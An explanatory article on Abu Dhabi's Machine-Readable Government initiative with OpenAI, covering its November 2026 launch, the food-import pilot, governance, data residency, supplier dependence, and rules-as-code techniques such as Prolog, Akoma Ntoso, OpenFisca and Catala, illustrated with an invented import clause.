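# Abu Dhabi's Machine-Readable Government initiative: turning policies and regulations into rules that AI systems can apply

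## The November 2026 announcement and its background

Machine-Readable Government (MRG) is an initiative of the Abu Dhabi Government and OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. It converts selected official policies and regulations into a form that software can use, so that AI systems can help civil servants check routine applications, such as those for permits or certificates, against the rules. The partners launched it on 2 November 2026, when a first pilot covering food imports was already running.

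### The launch

The fullest official account comes from WAM, the UAE's state news agency, which Gulf News published as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). According to WAM, MRG "translates a defined set of government policies and regulations into machine-readable form", and AI systems then "assist officials with routine regulatory compliance assessments". Each assessment can be traced to the governing rule, and officials oversee the final decisions and answer for them. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (DGE) leads the work. The pilot runs at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority (ADAFSA), and the AI models run on processors inside the UAE.

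Several of those terms are narrower than the initiative's name suggests. A "defined set" is only some of Abu Dhabi's rules, and the government has not said which ones. An "assessment" is a finding on whether an application meets the rules, and an official can accept or reject that finding. WAM also describes the pilot as "in production", which in software normally means that a system is doing real work, not just being tested. Real import applications therefore presumably pass through it, though the launch text does not include the number of cases.

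WAM calls MRG the world's first "AI-native" initiative of its kind. The claim to be first depends mostly on the term "AI-native", since other governments had put rules into executable form years earlier.

Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, witnessed the signing of four agreements that day after meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One was the MRG agreement. In the second, the state oil company ADNOC agreed with OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, to use OpenAI's models across its operations. *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a multi-year deal. Under the third, Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, will work with the same two companies on AI for investment analysis and risk assessment. The fourth is a five-year agreement between Inception42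 and OpenAI to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education in the UAE.

Most of the same-day coverage repeats the official account. Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*, credited the facts about MRG to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's press office. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) cautioned that AI-native government is a goal and that only one pilot exists today.

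Other details come only from the press, including the best-known one, faster approvals. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) reported that approvals which used to take days of manual review could take minutes, and Essaid (2026) reported the same promise in the headline *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*. WAM's text gives no processing times. CairoScene also printed terms on data ownership, limits on high-stakes uses and a list of planned services, which are specific enough to suggest an official briefing, though CairoScene did not name one. WAM describes the system as producing assessments, while CairoScene describes it as returning "decisions". WAM's official wording is safer to follow, particularly because CairoScene itself added that officials remain responsible for final decisions.

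### Whose rules, and what kind

Abu Dhabi is a city and also the largest of the seven emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates, a federation whose constitution divides the power to make law. Articles 120 and 121 assign subjects to the federation, including foreign affairs, defence, nationality, criminal law and labour relations. The emirates hold all powers that the constitution does not assign to the federation. A valid federal law prevails over any emirate rule that conflicts with it. Within these limits, Abu Dhabi has its own ruler, laws and departments, and an Executive Council chaired by the crown prince.

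MRG is an emirate-level initiative. The federal government handles AI separately, and in June 2026 it approved an artificial intelligence and data authority. According to the Government of Dubai Media Office, the authority's mandate includes standards for AI and data management and compliance across federal entities, which do not include DGE.

The division matters for any system that checks applications, because a single application can fall under both federal and emirate law. For example, the UAE has had a federal food safety law since 2015, and Abu Dhabi has had its own food law since 2008. A system that held only the emirate's rules could approve a food shipment that breaks a federal one. Abu Dhabi has not disclosed whether MRG's defined set includes federal texts.

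Four kinds of document come up repeatedly. A *law* is the top layer, and in Abu Dhabi the ruler issues it. A *regulation* is a more detailed set of binding rules that a public body makes under a law. A *policy* sets out how a government body intends to act or to treat cases; it guides officials first and the public only indirectly, and its wording tends to be looser. A *permit* is permission for a particular person or firm to do a particular thing. (A certificate is a close relative: it confirms that a product or business meets some standard.)

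To take an invented example, a food law might forbid the import of unsafe food. A regulation under it might require chilled poultry to arrive at 4°C or below. A policy might tell inspectors to check new suppliers before established ones. An importer would apply for a permit for a single shipment. MRG starts from the official wording of the law, regulation or policy, called the *source text*.

### Three meanings of "machine-readable"

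The phrase has at least three meanings, which differ considerably in how much the machine can do. Suppose the poultry rule above is clause 7 of its regulation.

In the weakest sense, a text is machine-readable if a computer can search it. A scanned page is only a picture until software converts it into characters. An official can then search for "poultry" and find clause 7, but the computer still has no record that 4°C is a limit or what the limit applies to.

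In a stronger sense, "machine-readable" means that the text has labelled structure. An editor or a program adds tags showing, for example, that a passage is clause 7, that it took effect on a certain date, that it concerns chilled poultry, and that 4°C is the maximum temperature on arrival. A program can then extract every temperature limit in force on a given day from fifty regulations at once, which helps anyone who has to keep those regulations consistent. It cannot yet determine whether an importer's shipment passes.

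In the strongest sense, a machine-readable rule is one that software can execute. Clause 7 becomes an instruction to report a failure under clause 7 if the product is chilled poultry and its temperature on arrival is above 4°C. Given a shipment of chilled poultry at 6°C, the program returns the failure and the clause number. A provision in this form is an *encoded rule*, and publishing or maintaining official rules this way is called *rules as code*. Governments tried this well before today's AI, with programmers and lawyers writing the code by hand.

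Language models make the steps of this ladder less distinct. A language model is an AI system, trained on very large amounts of text, that can read, write and reason about documents; OpenAI's GPT models are examples. It can usually work out from the plain words of clause 7 and the shipping papers that 6°C is too warm, without any encoded rule, so ordinary text is already "readable" to it in a fairly strong sense.

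The main reason to encode rules is that an encoded rule gives the same answer to the same facts every time, and a lawyer can inspect its logic before anyone relies on it. An AI model that reads the regulation afresh for each case may interpret it slightly differently from one case to the next, but it can handle untidy paperwork and wording that no programmer foresaw. The two approaches can also be combined. A model might draft the encoded rules from the source text, or extract the facts from an importer's documents and leave ordinary software to apply the rule.

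WAM's description of MRG fits any of these arrangements except perhaps plain searchable text. CairoScene says the system turns written policy into automated compliance checks, which suggests an executable format. Abu Dhabi has not disclosed the format, so it is unclear how much of each assessment comes from fixed rules and how much from a model's interpretation of the text.

### The goal of an AI-native government

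Abu Dhabi presents MRG as a step towards becoming the world's first "AI-native government", by which it means a government with AI built into all its processes by 2027. The goal comes from the Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027, which the government announced on 21 January 2025, according to law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Abu Dhabi Aims to be World's First Fully AI-Native Government* (2025). CairoScene lists MRG as part of that strategy.

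The three-year strategy has a budget of AED 13 billion, about $3.5 billion. The Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world’s first fully AI-native government* lists the targets: all government operations on a sovereign cloud (computing infrastructure under state control), all processes digital and automated, one shared system for managing government resources, and more than 200 AI solutions across public services. The department also forecast that the strategy would add more than AED 24 billion to the emirate's economy by 2027 and create over 5,000 jobs.

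There is no published test for being "AI-native". DGE's chairman, Ahmed Hisham Al Kuttab, spoke of integrating AI across all government systems, but the measurable targets cover cloud migration, processes and the number of AI solutions. The process target was originally to digitise *and automate* 100% of processes, but in its review of the first year, the Department of Government Enablement (2026) described it as 100% "end-to-end digitisation". This may only be a change of wording, but a process can be digital without being automated, for example when a clerk still has to read each online form.

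Residents see the strategy through TAMM, Abu Dhabi's single app and website for government services. Rashid (2026), in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*, described AutoGov, an optional TAMM feature from October 2025 that renews licences, pays bills and books routine health appointments. A resident sets preferences and consents once, and their car registration, for example, then renews automatically every year.

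Renewals like that are relatively easy to process, because usually nothing about the case has changed. A new permit is harder because somebody has to compare the facts of the application with rules in documents written for human readers. To help with that work, AI needs a dependable way to apply those rules to each case, and MRG addresses that need.

### From strategy to launch

Abu Dhabi was planning automated compliance checking at least a year before it announced MRG. In September 2025, the Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced that the next version of TAMM would include "predictive decision processing for routine approvals and compliance checks". The department did not mention encoded regulations or findings linked to specific clauses at that point, and MRG adds both.

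The same statement cited more than 100 AI use cases in over 40 government entities. CairoScene's report mentions use cases "currently active across 40 government entities" directly after a list of planned MRG applications. Given the statement's similar figure, CairoScene's number almost certainly describes AI across the whole government. The only reported MRG pilot is at ADAFSA.

OpenAI already had a large hardware project in the emirate before MRG. In May 2025 the company announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi*, 2025). G42 was among the partners. OpenAI described the project in *Introducing Stargate UAE* as the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, its programme for governments that want their own AI capacity.

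Abu Dhabi first turned to Microsoft for software inside government offices. The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) signed an agreement with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company, in March 2025 (The National, *Abu Dhabi signs deal with Microsoft to enhance government efficiency*, 2025). By July 2026 the deal had grown to 35,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which DGE made the standard AI productivity tool for the emirate's civil servants (DGE, 2026). In February 2026 DGE had also brought in Inception, another G42 company, for AI in procurement and human resources (DGE, 2026). OpenAI therefore joined several existing AI suppliers to the government, with a specific role through MRG.

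The start date of that job is less certain. WAM's text gives no start date for the partnership or the pilot, but a senior Abu Dhabi official told Essaid that the partnership began early in 2026. If the official meant the work on MRG itself, the partners went from a first agreement to a pilot in production in ten months at most.

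## Who runs the initiative, where the models run and who owns the data

Four organisations are known to be involved in the food-import pilot. DGE leads and governs it, ADAFSA uses it, OpenAI supplies the models, and Inception42 works on it with them. WAM's text in Gulf News confirms the first three roles, and Inception42's role comes from CairoScene. WAM names Inception42 in each of the other three agreements signed that day but not in its passage on MRG, so the company may be a contractor on this pilot without being a party to the initiative.

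### The partners and their roles

The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) runs shared systems, including TAMM, for the rest of Abu Dhabi's government. In March 2025 it also signed an agreement with Microsoft and Core42 "on behalf of the Abu Dhabi Government" for a sovereign cloud able to handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day (Department of Government Enablement, 2025).

Much of DGE's influence over other departments comes from those shared systems. In *TAMM & AI in Government*, Yovchev (2026) interviewed Wesam Lootah, a director general at DGE, who said that government entities now connect to common infrastructure, data standards and AI tools instead of maintaining their own. Lootah considered connecting more than 40 entities more an organisational problem than a technical one, because each has its own data and way of working. A department that relies on DGE for its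 cloud and public app has strong reasons to cooperate when DGE proposes an AI system. Abu Dhabi has not published anything about MRG that makes clear whether DGE can also order an unwilling department to join.

ADAFSA supplies the cases. Its officials presumably also decide what a disputed clause of the food rules means, since DGE is not a food regulator. WAM describes the initiative as "led and governed" by DGE, but Abu Dhabi has not disclosed how the two bodies divide the work. If an encoded rule misstated a temperature limit, either body might be responsible for finding the error and approving the correction.

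OpenAI provides the models and the service that runs them. WAM does not say which model MRG uses, although it specifies GPT models for the ADNOC agreement of the same day.

Inception42's role is the least clear, because CairoScene mentions only a "collaboration". Under the company's five-year agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI provides models and AI engineering, while Inception42 provides applied AI work and consultancy. If the pilot follows the same split, Inception42's staff would connect the model to ADAFSA's systems and work with its officials. The company has larger plans elsewhere. Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government* (2026) reported a goal of automating 50% of federal government operations within two years, with systems that need only limited human intervention. MRG is more cautious, at least as described, because an official makes the final decision.

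Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council has a wider remit than any of these bodies. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it steers AI infrastructure and investment across the emirate.

The federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority has no announced role in MRG. Global Government Forum's *UAE creates dedicated artificial intelligence and data authority* (2026) reported that the authority will merge the federal AI office with the UAE Data Office and take over the telecoms regulator's digital government work. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, chairs it. The authority's standards for government data could still affect MRG indirectly by changing how anyone encodes the federal food rules.

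### The February 2026 agreement with Inception

The G42 company that DGE brought in for procurement and human resources in February 2026 was called Inception. (The names suggest that Inception42 is a successor or a close relative, but WAM's November text does not explain the connection.)

DGE and Inception agreed to develop and deploy (In)Government, a suite of AI products for back-office work. The procurement software is meant to register suppliers automatically, place repeat orders through "virtual purchasing assistants", help officials write requests for proposals, and analyse contracts. The human resources software supports Mawaheb, the government's talent platform, and uses data on hiring and retention to better match Emiratis with jobs. The Department of Government Enablement (2026) expected about 25 AI use cases from procurement and at least ten from human resources.

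That announcement doesn't cover encoding regulations, but Lootah described a method called "domain rewiring", which means taking a whole area of work and asking what it would look like if the government built it today with AI. MRG appears to apply the same idea to compliance checks.

The agreement also creates a possible conflict of interest. Software from one G42 company is to help Abu Dhabi register suppliers, negotiate with them and analyse their contracts, while other G42 companies are among those suppliers. The announcement includes no safeguard against this.

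### Ownership and investment links

G42 is a company, but it is hard to separate from the state. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He is also a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairs the emirate's AI council. Mubadala also supports G42, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, and its chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, was a member of the same council in March 2025. Both men were present when DGE made its cloud agreement with Microsoft and Core42 that month.

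The investment links to OpenAI run mostly through MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor that Mubadala also supports. MGX took part in OpenAI's funding round of October 2024. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, OpenAI, alongside MGX and the Japanese firm SoftBank, announced the Stargate Project in January 2025, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres in the United States. The day after the MRG launch, Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were discussing taking part in a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

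Abu Dhabi's state-linked investors help finance OpenAI and gain if it grows, so the government and its supplier are not fully independent of each other. OpenAI's models are among the strongest available, and a neutral buyer might well have chosen them too, but outsiders have little evidence for judging whether Abu Dhabi chose them on merit.

### The path of an application's data

Abu Dhabi has described only part of what happens to an application's data. A request to a hosted language model generally follows the path below. The example uses the invented poultry importer and its clause 7.

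1. The importer submits an application with supporting documents, such as a temperature record, and a government system stores them.
2. Software selects what the model needs, which might be the documents, some instructions and the relevant clauses, and sends it in encrypted form to a data centre.
3. A server there decrypts the request and the model processes it on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Running a trained model on new material in this way is called *inference*.
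4. The result, perhaps a finding that the shipment arrived at 6°C and fails clause 7, returns to the government system, where an official reviews it.

WAM reports that AI processing goes through "OpenAI's UAE inference residency", with "real-time model computation" running on GPUs in UAE data centres. Stanciuc calls this OpenAI's local inference service, and the general term is *in-country inference*. CairoScene adds that the computing follows local cybersecurity requirements.

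The importer's documents probably go first to the cloud that DGE ordered in 2025, but Abu Dhabi has not disclosed whether ADAFSA keeps its import applications there. That cloud is Core42's Sovereign Public Cloud, which runs on Microsoft's Azure technology with a layer of Core42 controls called Insight. If ADAFSA does use it, Core42, a G42 company, handles the documents with Microsoft's technology before OpenAI's service does.

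A model can process a document in Abu Dhabi while a log of the request is stored on a server in another country, where engineers might use it to investigate faults or misuse. WAM's wording covers "real-time model computation" but not logs or backups, so it doesn't guarantee that those stay in the UAE, though the contract may well require it.

Encryption protects a document while it is sent over a network or stored on a disk, but the text ordinarily has to be decrypted before the model can process it, so the operator of the servers could in principle see it at that point. Some newer chips can isolate a computation even from the operator, but Abu Dhabi has not disclosed whether MRG uses that feature.

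The exposure is fairly modest for food imports, since the documents mostly contain commercial information such as suppliers' names, product details and laboratory results. The UAE is planning stricter arrangements for its most sensitive data. The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026) reported an agreement to develop a separate AI cloud for secret and top-secret government work.

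### Stargate UAE and the supply of chips

WAM does not name the data centres that MRG uses. Stargate UAE is the obvious candidate, but its first 200 megawatts were running late. In December 2025, Al Mubarak expected them in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National (2025). By June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the date for the first phase of the wider campus as "before the end of this year". On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* described the 200 megawatts as still expected. The MRG pilot was in production a week later, so it probably started on other processors in the UAE.

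Stargate UAE will matter if MRG grows. The full one-gigawatt cluster will cost $30 billion, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said it could connect every UAE government agency to the most advanced AI models. Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is developing the site. According to TechGist Africa's *G42's Stargate UAE*, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster and Nvidia will supply the processors. OpenAI may therefore eventually run the machines MRG uses as well as supply its model.

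The cluster is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus, and war may change the plans for the rest. In March 2026, Iranian missile and drone attacks on Gulf states, launched in retaliation for American and Israeli airstrikes, damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE a potential target. Sources told Reuters in September that the UAE would probably spread the later phases across several sites, and that officials were considering air defences and underground halls. The sources expected the first phase to go ahead with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

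MRG's commitment to running its models inside the UAE makes this risk harder to manage. A company whose servers fail in one country can usually send its requests to another, but MRG would break its own location rule by doing so. It therefore needs spare capacity inside the UAE or a way to work without the model. ADAFSA's officials could presumably go back to checking applications by hand, as long as the authority keeps enough people who know how.

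The UAE also needs American permission to get the chips. In May 2025 the two governments agreed a technology framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents this framework as the basis for the campus. According to Crowell & Moring, the White House said at the time that it would allow the UAE hundreds of thousands of the most advanced chips. Reuters reported that in return the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres.

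In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 itself of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The business site UAE Preferred credited the approval with speeding up construction. G42 can now legally obtain advanced chips, but only under US licences, and a future administration could tighten the terms. The finance magazine The Asset noted that little is known about how the US-UAE agreement deals with national security concerns.

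### What in-country inference leaves open

In-country inference means that the model runs on computers in the UAE. An importer's documents do not have to leave the country for a model to process them, and UAE authorities have physical jurisdiction over the building that houses the computers. That building must also hold a copy of the model's *weights*, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, because the model cannot run without them.

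Storing a copy of the weights in the UAE would not by itself give Abu Dhabi control of them. OpenAI does not publish the weights of its leading GPT models, and a supplier can encrypt weights so that only its own software can load them. If OpenAI does this in the UAE, as seems likely, Abu Dhabi could not keep running the model after a dispute or give the weights to a local laboratory to examine or adapt.

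The supplier normally also decides when to replace a model. OpenAI regularly retires old versions, and a new version may interpret the same clause differently, so each change would require retesting. A customer can negotiate a fixed version, a notice period or a right to refuse an update. Abu Dhabi may have negotiated such terms, but it has not published any.

A data centre in Abu Dhabi is subject to UAE law, but OpenAI, as an American company, is also subject to US law. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, American authorities with a valid order can require covered providers to hand over data in their possession or control, even when the servers are abroad. US export rules could also require OpenAI to limit or stop a service. Neither is likely in a routine case such as a shipment of chilled poultry, but both would matter more if MRG moved on to files about people or public contracts.

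UAE law may protect an individual applicant less than the word "sovereign" implies. The federal data protection law of 2021 exempts government data and the government authorities that process personal data. Abu Dhabi's own rules and the contract with the suppliers would therefore be an importer's main protection.

### Data ownership and training

CairoScene reported that the Abu Dhabi Government keeps ownership of data generated through the system and that nobody uses that data to train AI models. Neither term appears in WAM's text, but both are plausible. OpenAI's standard terms for business customers already exclude their data from training unless the customer agrees otherwise, so Abu Dhabi would not have needed a special concession.

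The ownership term covers "data generated through the system", which clearly includes the assessments and probably includes the record of how the system reached them. It may not include the documents an importer submits, which the importer may still own, or the encoded rules. Those rules could be the most valuable part, because writing and checking them takes expert work and every later assessment relies on them. If Inception42 or OpenAI wrote some of them, the contract would need to specify who may reuse them.

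A ban on training also doesn't prevent a supplier from keeping data for a time, or its staff from looking at a request while fixing a fault. The customer has to restrict each of these separately.

The ban also has a drawback, because the model does not learn automatically when an ADAFSA official rejects a wrong assessment. Somebody has to change the encoded rule or the model's instructions. This may be preferable for a government, since such a change leaves a record that a lawyer can check, while a change to a model's weights is very hard to inspect.

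### Dependence on a foreign supplier

The arguments for using OpenAI are mostly capability and speed. Import paperwork arrives in many languages and formats, and a stronger model should misread less of it. Abu Dhabi also gets engineers who know the model, and it avoids the expense of developing a comparable one. The pilot was in production within about ten months of the start Essaid reported, and developing a frontier model locally would almost certainly have taken longer.

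The Asset argued more broadly that chips are so expensive, supply chains so complex and the largest technology firms so dominant that hardly any country can do without trusted foreign partners. That seems right for chips and frontier models, but some government tasks may not need a frontier model. The UAE has models of its own, including the Arabic-language Jais, and a government can run any model with downloadable weights on its own servers for as long as it likes. If MRG relies mainly on encoded rules and uses the model only to extract facts from documents, a somewhat weaker model under Abu Dhabi's full control might be good enough, at least as a backup.

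On sovereignty, DGE emphasizes shared infrastructure and rules set before a system goes live. Lootah told Yovchev that sovereign data systems and common AI capabilities make AI sustainable at this scale, and that each deployment involves explicit decisions about where AI supports a professional and where a person keeps full authority. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, argued in 2025 that the Core42 cloud lets government bodies keep sovereignty over their data while using a very large provider's technology.

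These are reasonable answers to the worry that foreigners might see or misuse government data, but they do much less to address dependence on OpenAI. Abu Dhabi could own every document and assessment and still be stuck if OpenAI withdrew a model or doubled its price, or if the US government restricted the service. The financial ties make a sudden break less likely, because OpenAI would be risking an important source of capital. But they offer little protection against a US government decision, which OpenAI would have to obey.

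How much it would cost to change supplier depends largely on the encoding format, which has not been disclosed. If clause 7 exists as executable code in an open format that the government owns, DGE could connect another model to read the documents, test it and keep using the same rules. If the rule exists mainly as instructions tuned to one OpenAI model, DGE would have to rewrite and recheck a good part of the defined set. Abu Dhabi buys several AI products, but that doesn't make the rules portable. Its suppliers also have financial ties to each other. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and agreed in 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in G42.

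Many of these questions remain open because neither Abu Dhabi nor OpenAI has published a contract. They have not announced a price for MRG or said whether DGE held a competitive tender. The five-year term applies to the agreement between Inception42 and OpenAI, and WAM gives no duration for MRG. The terms on which Abu Dhabi could leave are not public either, including how much notice OpenAI must give before it changes or withdraws the model.

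## How a regulation can be encoded for machines

The only details about the form of Abu Dhabi's encoded rules are that they share a common format, according to CairoScene, and that each result links to the clauses it is based on. The launch announcements, including WAM's text in Gulf News, do not name a rule language or include a schema (the specification of a format) or a sample rule.

A common format could be labelled text, executable code or simply numbered clauses for a language model to read. Lawyers and programmers elsewhere have worked on all three, and their experience roughly shows what each would let Abu Dhabi do.

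### Law as a logic program

The best-known early attempt to encode a law dates from 1986, when Sergot, Sadri and colleagues described how they had turned a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a computer program. They saw much of statute law as a set of definitions, and this Act defines British citizenship. Like most statutes, it also has complicated sentences, vague terms and references to earlier laws. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, part of a research project on law and computing, classes the work as a proof of concept that covered parts of the Act.

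The program was written in Prolog, a language in which each statement has the form "this conclusion holds if these conditions hold". The Act's first section fits that form well. Its rule, slightly simplified, is that a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a British citizen or was settled there. To determine whether Peter is a citizen, the program starts from that conclusion and works backwards through the conditions, checking where and when he was born and then his parents' status. If his mother's citizenship is in question, the program applies the Act's rules to her too. It can then list every clause it used, which is essentially the traceability that Abu Dhabi promises.

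A program like this also needs a way to answer no. A statute often lists the conditions under which someone is a citizen and leaves the reader to infer that nobody else is. Prolog makes a similar inference by treating whatever it cannot prove as false. This works if the program has all the relevant rules and facts. But if a clerk forgot to enter the mother's citizenship, the program would treat her as a foreigner even though nobody has checked. An import system could make the same mistake with a health certificate that an importer holds but has not yet uploaded.

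Governments took up the idea much later. *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), from the Legislative Drafting Office of Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, traces the rules-as-code movement to New Zealand in 2018. New Zealand's early ambitions were fairly limited. Digital.govt.nz's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* applied the idea to "particular types of rules", such as calculations and the eligibility criteria for a benefit. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have since tried their own versions, according to the OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026). Austria has a government project, *Law as Code* (2025), that uses logic programming much as the 1986 work did. These governments do not all mean the same thing by "rules as code", and COHUBICOL found no settled consensus on what it is or should be.

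### An invented import rule, encoded

Food import rules are only partly of the kind that New Zealand had in mind. Suppose that clause 12 of the invented food regulation, the one with the poultry limit in clause 7, reads as follows:

> A chilled food consignment may be released if (a) the importer is registered, (b) a health certificate accompanies it, and (c) at least half its shelf life remains on arrival, unless the authority accepts less for good reason.

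Before writing any code, an encoder has to take the sentence apart.

| Part | Wording in clause 12 | What the encoder has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | "chilled food", "shelf life", "arrival" | A meaning for each, from another clause or from ADAFSA |
| Conditions | (a), (b) and (c) | The register, the certificate and three dates |
| Exception | "unless the authority accepts less for good reason" | A link to the condition that it displaces |
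| Clause references | 12(a), 12(b), 12(c) | A label on each line of code, for findings to cite |

In pseudocode, which is an informal stand-in for a real programming language, the result might look like this:

```
total_life      =  expiry_date - production_date
remaining_life  =  expiry_date - arrival_date

12(a)   importer_ok     if  the importer is on the register on arrival_date
12(b)   certificate_ok  if  a health certificate covers this consignment
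12(c)   shelf_life_ok   if  remaining_life >= total_life / 2

12, exception to (c)
        shelf_life_ok   if  ASK OFFICIAL: has the authority accepted
                            a shorter life for good reason?

12      may_release     if  the food is chilled
                        and importer_ok
                        and certificate_ok
                        and shelf_life_ok
```

Checking condition (c) takes only arithmetic. A consignment of yoghurt produced on 1 March and expiring on 10 April has a total life of 40 days. It passes if it arrives on 19 March, with 22 days remaining, but fails under 12(c) if it arrives on 25 March, with 16 days remaining.

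No such calculation exists for "good reason". A storm that delayed the ship might be one, and so might a local shortage of baby formula. An importer's poor planning probably isn't, though the answer might change if a hospital is waiting for the food. Lawyers call a term like this *open-textured*, meaning that applying it takes judgement and nobody can list in advance every case it covers. The pseudocode therefore stops at that point and refers the question to an official.

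An encoder could instead replace "good reason" with a list, such as storms, port closures and declared shortages. A computer could then apply the whole clause, but the rule would have changed, because the original lets the authority accept a reason that nobody thought of beforehand. The OECD warns against making such changes silently and wants elements that need interpretation or discretion to stay visible in the code. A language model could also read the importer's letter and suggest whether the reason is good. This may help a busy official, but the suggestion would be the model's judgement, and the system should label it as such.

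### Structured markup and rule languages

The simplest way to encode clause 12 is to label its text without changing the wording. *Akoma Ntoso*, an international standard for doing this, grew out of a United Nations project for African parliaments. It uses XML, a general format for putting tags around text. An editor tags clause 12 and each of its three conditions with a unique identifier, and records the language of the text and the dates each version was in force. Software can then show the wording that applied last March or follow a link from an assessment to condition (c), but it cannot work out from labels alone whether the yoghurt passes.

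Good identifiers are useful even without executable code. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office now gives every paragraph of a draft an identifier that both people and computers can read, and uses these identifiers to attach pop-up definitions to defined terms. An assessment in MRG needs at least something similar, because an official who received a finding that cited only "the food regulation" would have to search the regulation for the relevant paragraph.

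*LegalRuleML* is a companion standard for the logic of a rule. An encoder can use it to mark a provision as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, to record which rule overrides which, and to link each rule to its source paragraph. It can also store competing interpretations of the same clause, which is useful when a regulator hasn't settled what a term such as "arrival" means. But LegalRuleML is a format for storing and exchanging rules, so a government would need separate software to run them.

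Two French systems, OpenFisca and Catala, produce code that runs. OpenFisca is open source, and programmers mostly use it for taxes and benefits. They write each calculation as a formula in Python, a common programming language, and keep the numbers in separate files with the date each took effect. The "half" in clause 12 would be one of those numbers. If the authority raised it to two thirds from 1 January, an editor would add a line with the new value and its date, and the formula would stay the same.

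Catala is a programming language for law, designed around the way statutes handle exceptions (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, *Catala*, 2021). A statute usually gives the general rule first and the special cases later, sometimes many pages later, while programmers normally test for the special cases first. The paper's main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts profit from the sale of a main home. One paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000, the next raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and a later one cancels the exemption for people who used it in the previous two years. If a programmer moves the special cases to the front, a tax lawyer can no longer compare the code with the statute line by line.

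Catala keeps the statute's order. Its basic unit, called a default term, has the form

⟨ exceptions | condition :– consequence ⟩

and the program evaluates it in a fixed sequence:

1. It checks every exception first. If exactly one applies, that exception supplies the answer.
2. If two or more apply, the program stops and reports a conflict.
3. If none applies and the condition is true, the consequence is the answer.
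4. If none applies and the condition is false, the term gives no answer, and a rule elsewhere may supply one.

The second step is the most interesting for a regulator because it exposes conflicts between exceptions. Suppose that one exception to clause 12(c) let small shops import food with a third of its shelf life left, while another required two thirds for baby food. A small shop importing baby food would fall under both. Many ordinary programs would apply whichever exception the programmer wrote first, without reporting the conflict. Catala stops until somebody decides which exception has priority.

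A Catala file places each paragraph of the law directly above the code for it. Merigoux and colleagues recommend that a lawyer and a programmer write the code together. They designed the language's wording with lawyers, who preferred full keywords to the compact notation programmers like. While encoding the French family benefits rules in Catala, they found a bug in the official implementation.

They also proved mathematically that the core steps of turning Catala into executable code are correct. The proof does not cover the earlier step of translating the law into Catala, where a person has to decide what the words mean. *CUTECat* (2024), which presents a tool for testing Catala programs, also notes that a translation of law into code is a legal interpretation and can be wrong, even when lawyers and programmers write it together.

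The choice of language also affects who can maintain the rules. Merigoux and others reverse-engineered the French income tax calculation and found a system designed in 1990, with 80,000 lines in a language the tax authority had created and 6,000 lines of hand-written code to patch it. Only a handful of experts could audit it. DGE could end up in a similar position if only a supplier's engineers could read its encoded rules.

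### Clauses that a language model reads directly

MRG might not use a rule language. DGE could store clause 12 as ordinary text, with its number and dates attached, and have a language model compare it with the importer's documents and cite 12(c).

Having an AI model apply the regulation's text directly would take much less work to set up, since nobody would have to write or test code for each clause. A model can also recognise a Brazilian veterinary document as a health certificate, whereas with ordinary code somebody has to enter that fact first.

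However, a link to 12(c) shows only which clause the model relied on, not whether it subtracted the right dates. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office noticed this problem in chatbots that local firms had built on the island's legislation. Even when a chatbot seemed to have applied a definition correctly, nobody could check whether or how it had done so. More accurate models would make fewer errors, but an official would still have to redo the reasoning to verify a particular answer.

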